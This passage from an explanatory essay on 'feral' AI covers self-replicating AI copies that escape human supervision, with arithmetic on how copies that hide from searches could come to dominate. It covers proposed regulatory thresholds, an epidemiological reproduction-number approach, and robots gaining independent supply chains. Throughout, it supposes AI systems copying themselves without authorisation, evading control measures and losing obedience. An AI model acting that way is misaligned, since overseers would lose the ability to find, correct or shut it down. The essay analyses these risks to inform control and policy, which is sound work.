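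Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running, and one in 10,000 has a heritable feature that hides it from searches. A search that deletes 99.9% of the others leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 100 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 0.01% to about 9%. If both kinds then multiply equally and a second search is just as thorough, the hidden share will reach 99%.

Boudry accepts that AI that had "gone feral", meaning it reproduced without human supervision, would be very hard to stamp out. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his essay, he points out that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He compares it to the arms race between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without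 a real catastrophe. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because, as Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses copy themselves without a source of variation. They therefore do not evolve, and defenders have mainly had to keep up with human programmers.

Escaped AI would at least start out tame. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails, because they descend from animals that people bred. But the AI's obedience could decay, as the stored facts did in Hintze's models, unless obedience helped the AI reproduce.

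Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require such controls. They would assess the software around a model as well as the model itself, looking for five properties:

- The system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
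- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, market success or the ability to evade controls.
- It has access to outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Developers of high-impact systems would have to keep records of each system's ancestry. They would not be allowed to release a system that could obtain cloud computers for itself or deploy itself without supervision.

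These are useful questions, because a system could be evolvable without being especially intelligent. But most of the limits that Rana and Singh call thresholds are prohibitions without numbers. One suitable number would be the average number of further copies that each unauthorised AI copy makes before someone shuts it down, similar to the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for diseases.

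If each copy makes an average of 0.8 new copies, one escaped copy leads on average to 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5, copies in all, including itself, and the line then dies out. If the average is 1.2, the population grows 38-fold in twenty generations. Controlling these systems therefore requires keeping the average below 1 for every variant, including new ones, which can be done without catching every copy.

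Preventing escapes still matters, because each one could produce a better-hidden variant. If one copy in 10,000 is such a variant and each escape leads to five copies, about one escape in 2,000 will produce one. After a thousand escapes, the chance that at least one such variant has appeared is about 40%.

### What robots would change

AI software depends on people for processors, electricity and replacement parts. People could stop a runaway population by switching off its computers, although this would do great harm if hospitals and banks needed the same ones. Boudry takes some comfort from the fact that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One reason is that a parasite usually dies with its host, and AI software is in a similar position. Selection has no foresight, so AI might still evolve to do enormous damage, but if it ruined the economy that supplied its chips and power, it would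 eventually stop running too.

Robots could end this dependence by running the mines, power stations and chip plants and by building more robots. The AI population would then have complete closure. It would be less like a parasite and more like a competing species, which can outlive the species it displaces. Nothing today is close to this, and chips would probably be among the last parts people had to supply.

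Cutting off the supply of new chips would stop a population of such robots only slowly. If the robots ran the data centres and power stations but could not make processors, and a tenth of the remaining processors failed each year, about 35% would still be working after ten years. To be able to stop the population reliably, people would also need to control its energy supply.

Physical reproduction is easier to monitor than software copying, because factories are large and take time to build. Eiben and colleagues have proposed that new robots should come only from a central facility that people can shut down. Robots could exchange genomes elsewhere but could not build offspring there. The idea resembles the broadcast architecture, in which machines depend on an outside transmitter for their building instructions.

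The drawback of central control is slower growth. A facility that makes 100 robots a day would produce 73,000 in two years. Robots that built one another and doubled in number every month would go from one to nearly 17 million in the same time. Anyone who wanted a large robot workforce quickly, on the Moon for example, would have a strong incentive to give up central control.

A central facility also protects people only while they control it. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight over a factory in a walled jungle, and the winners program its 3D printers to make their offspring. The robots can reproduce only at the factory, so they evolve to be good at capturing it.
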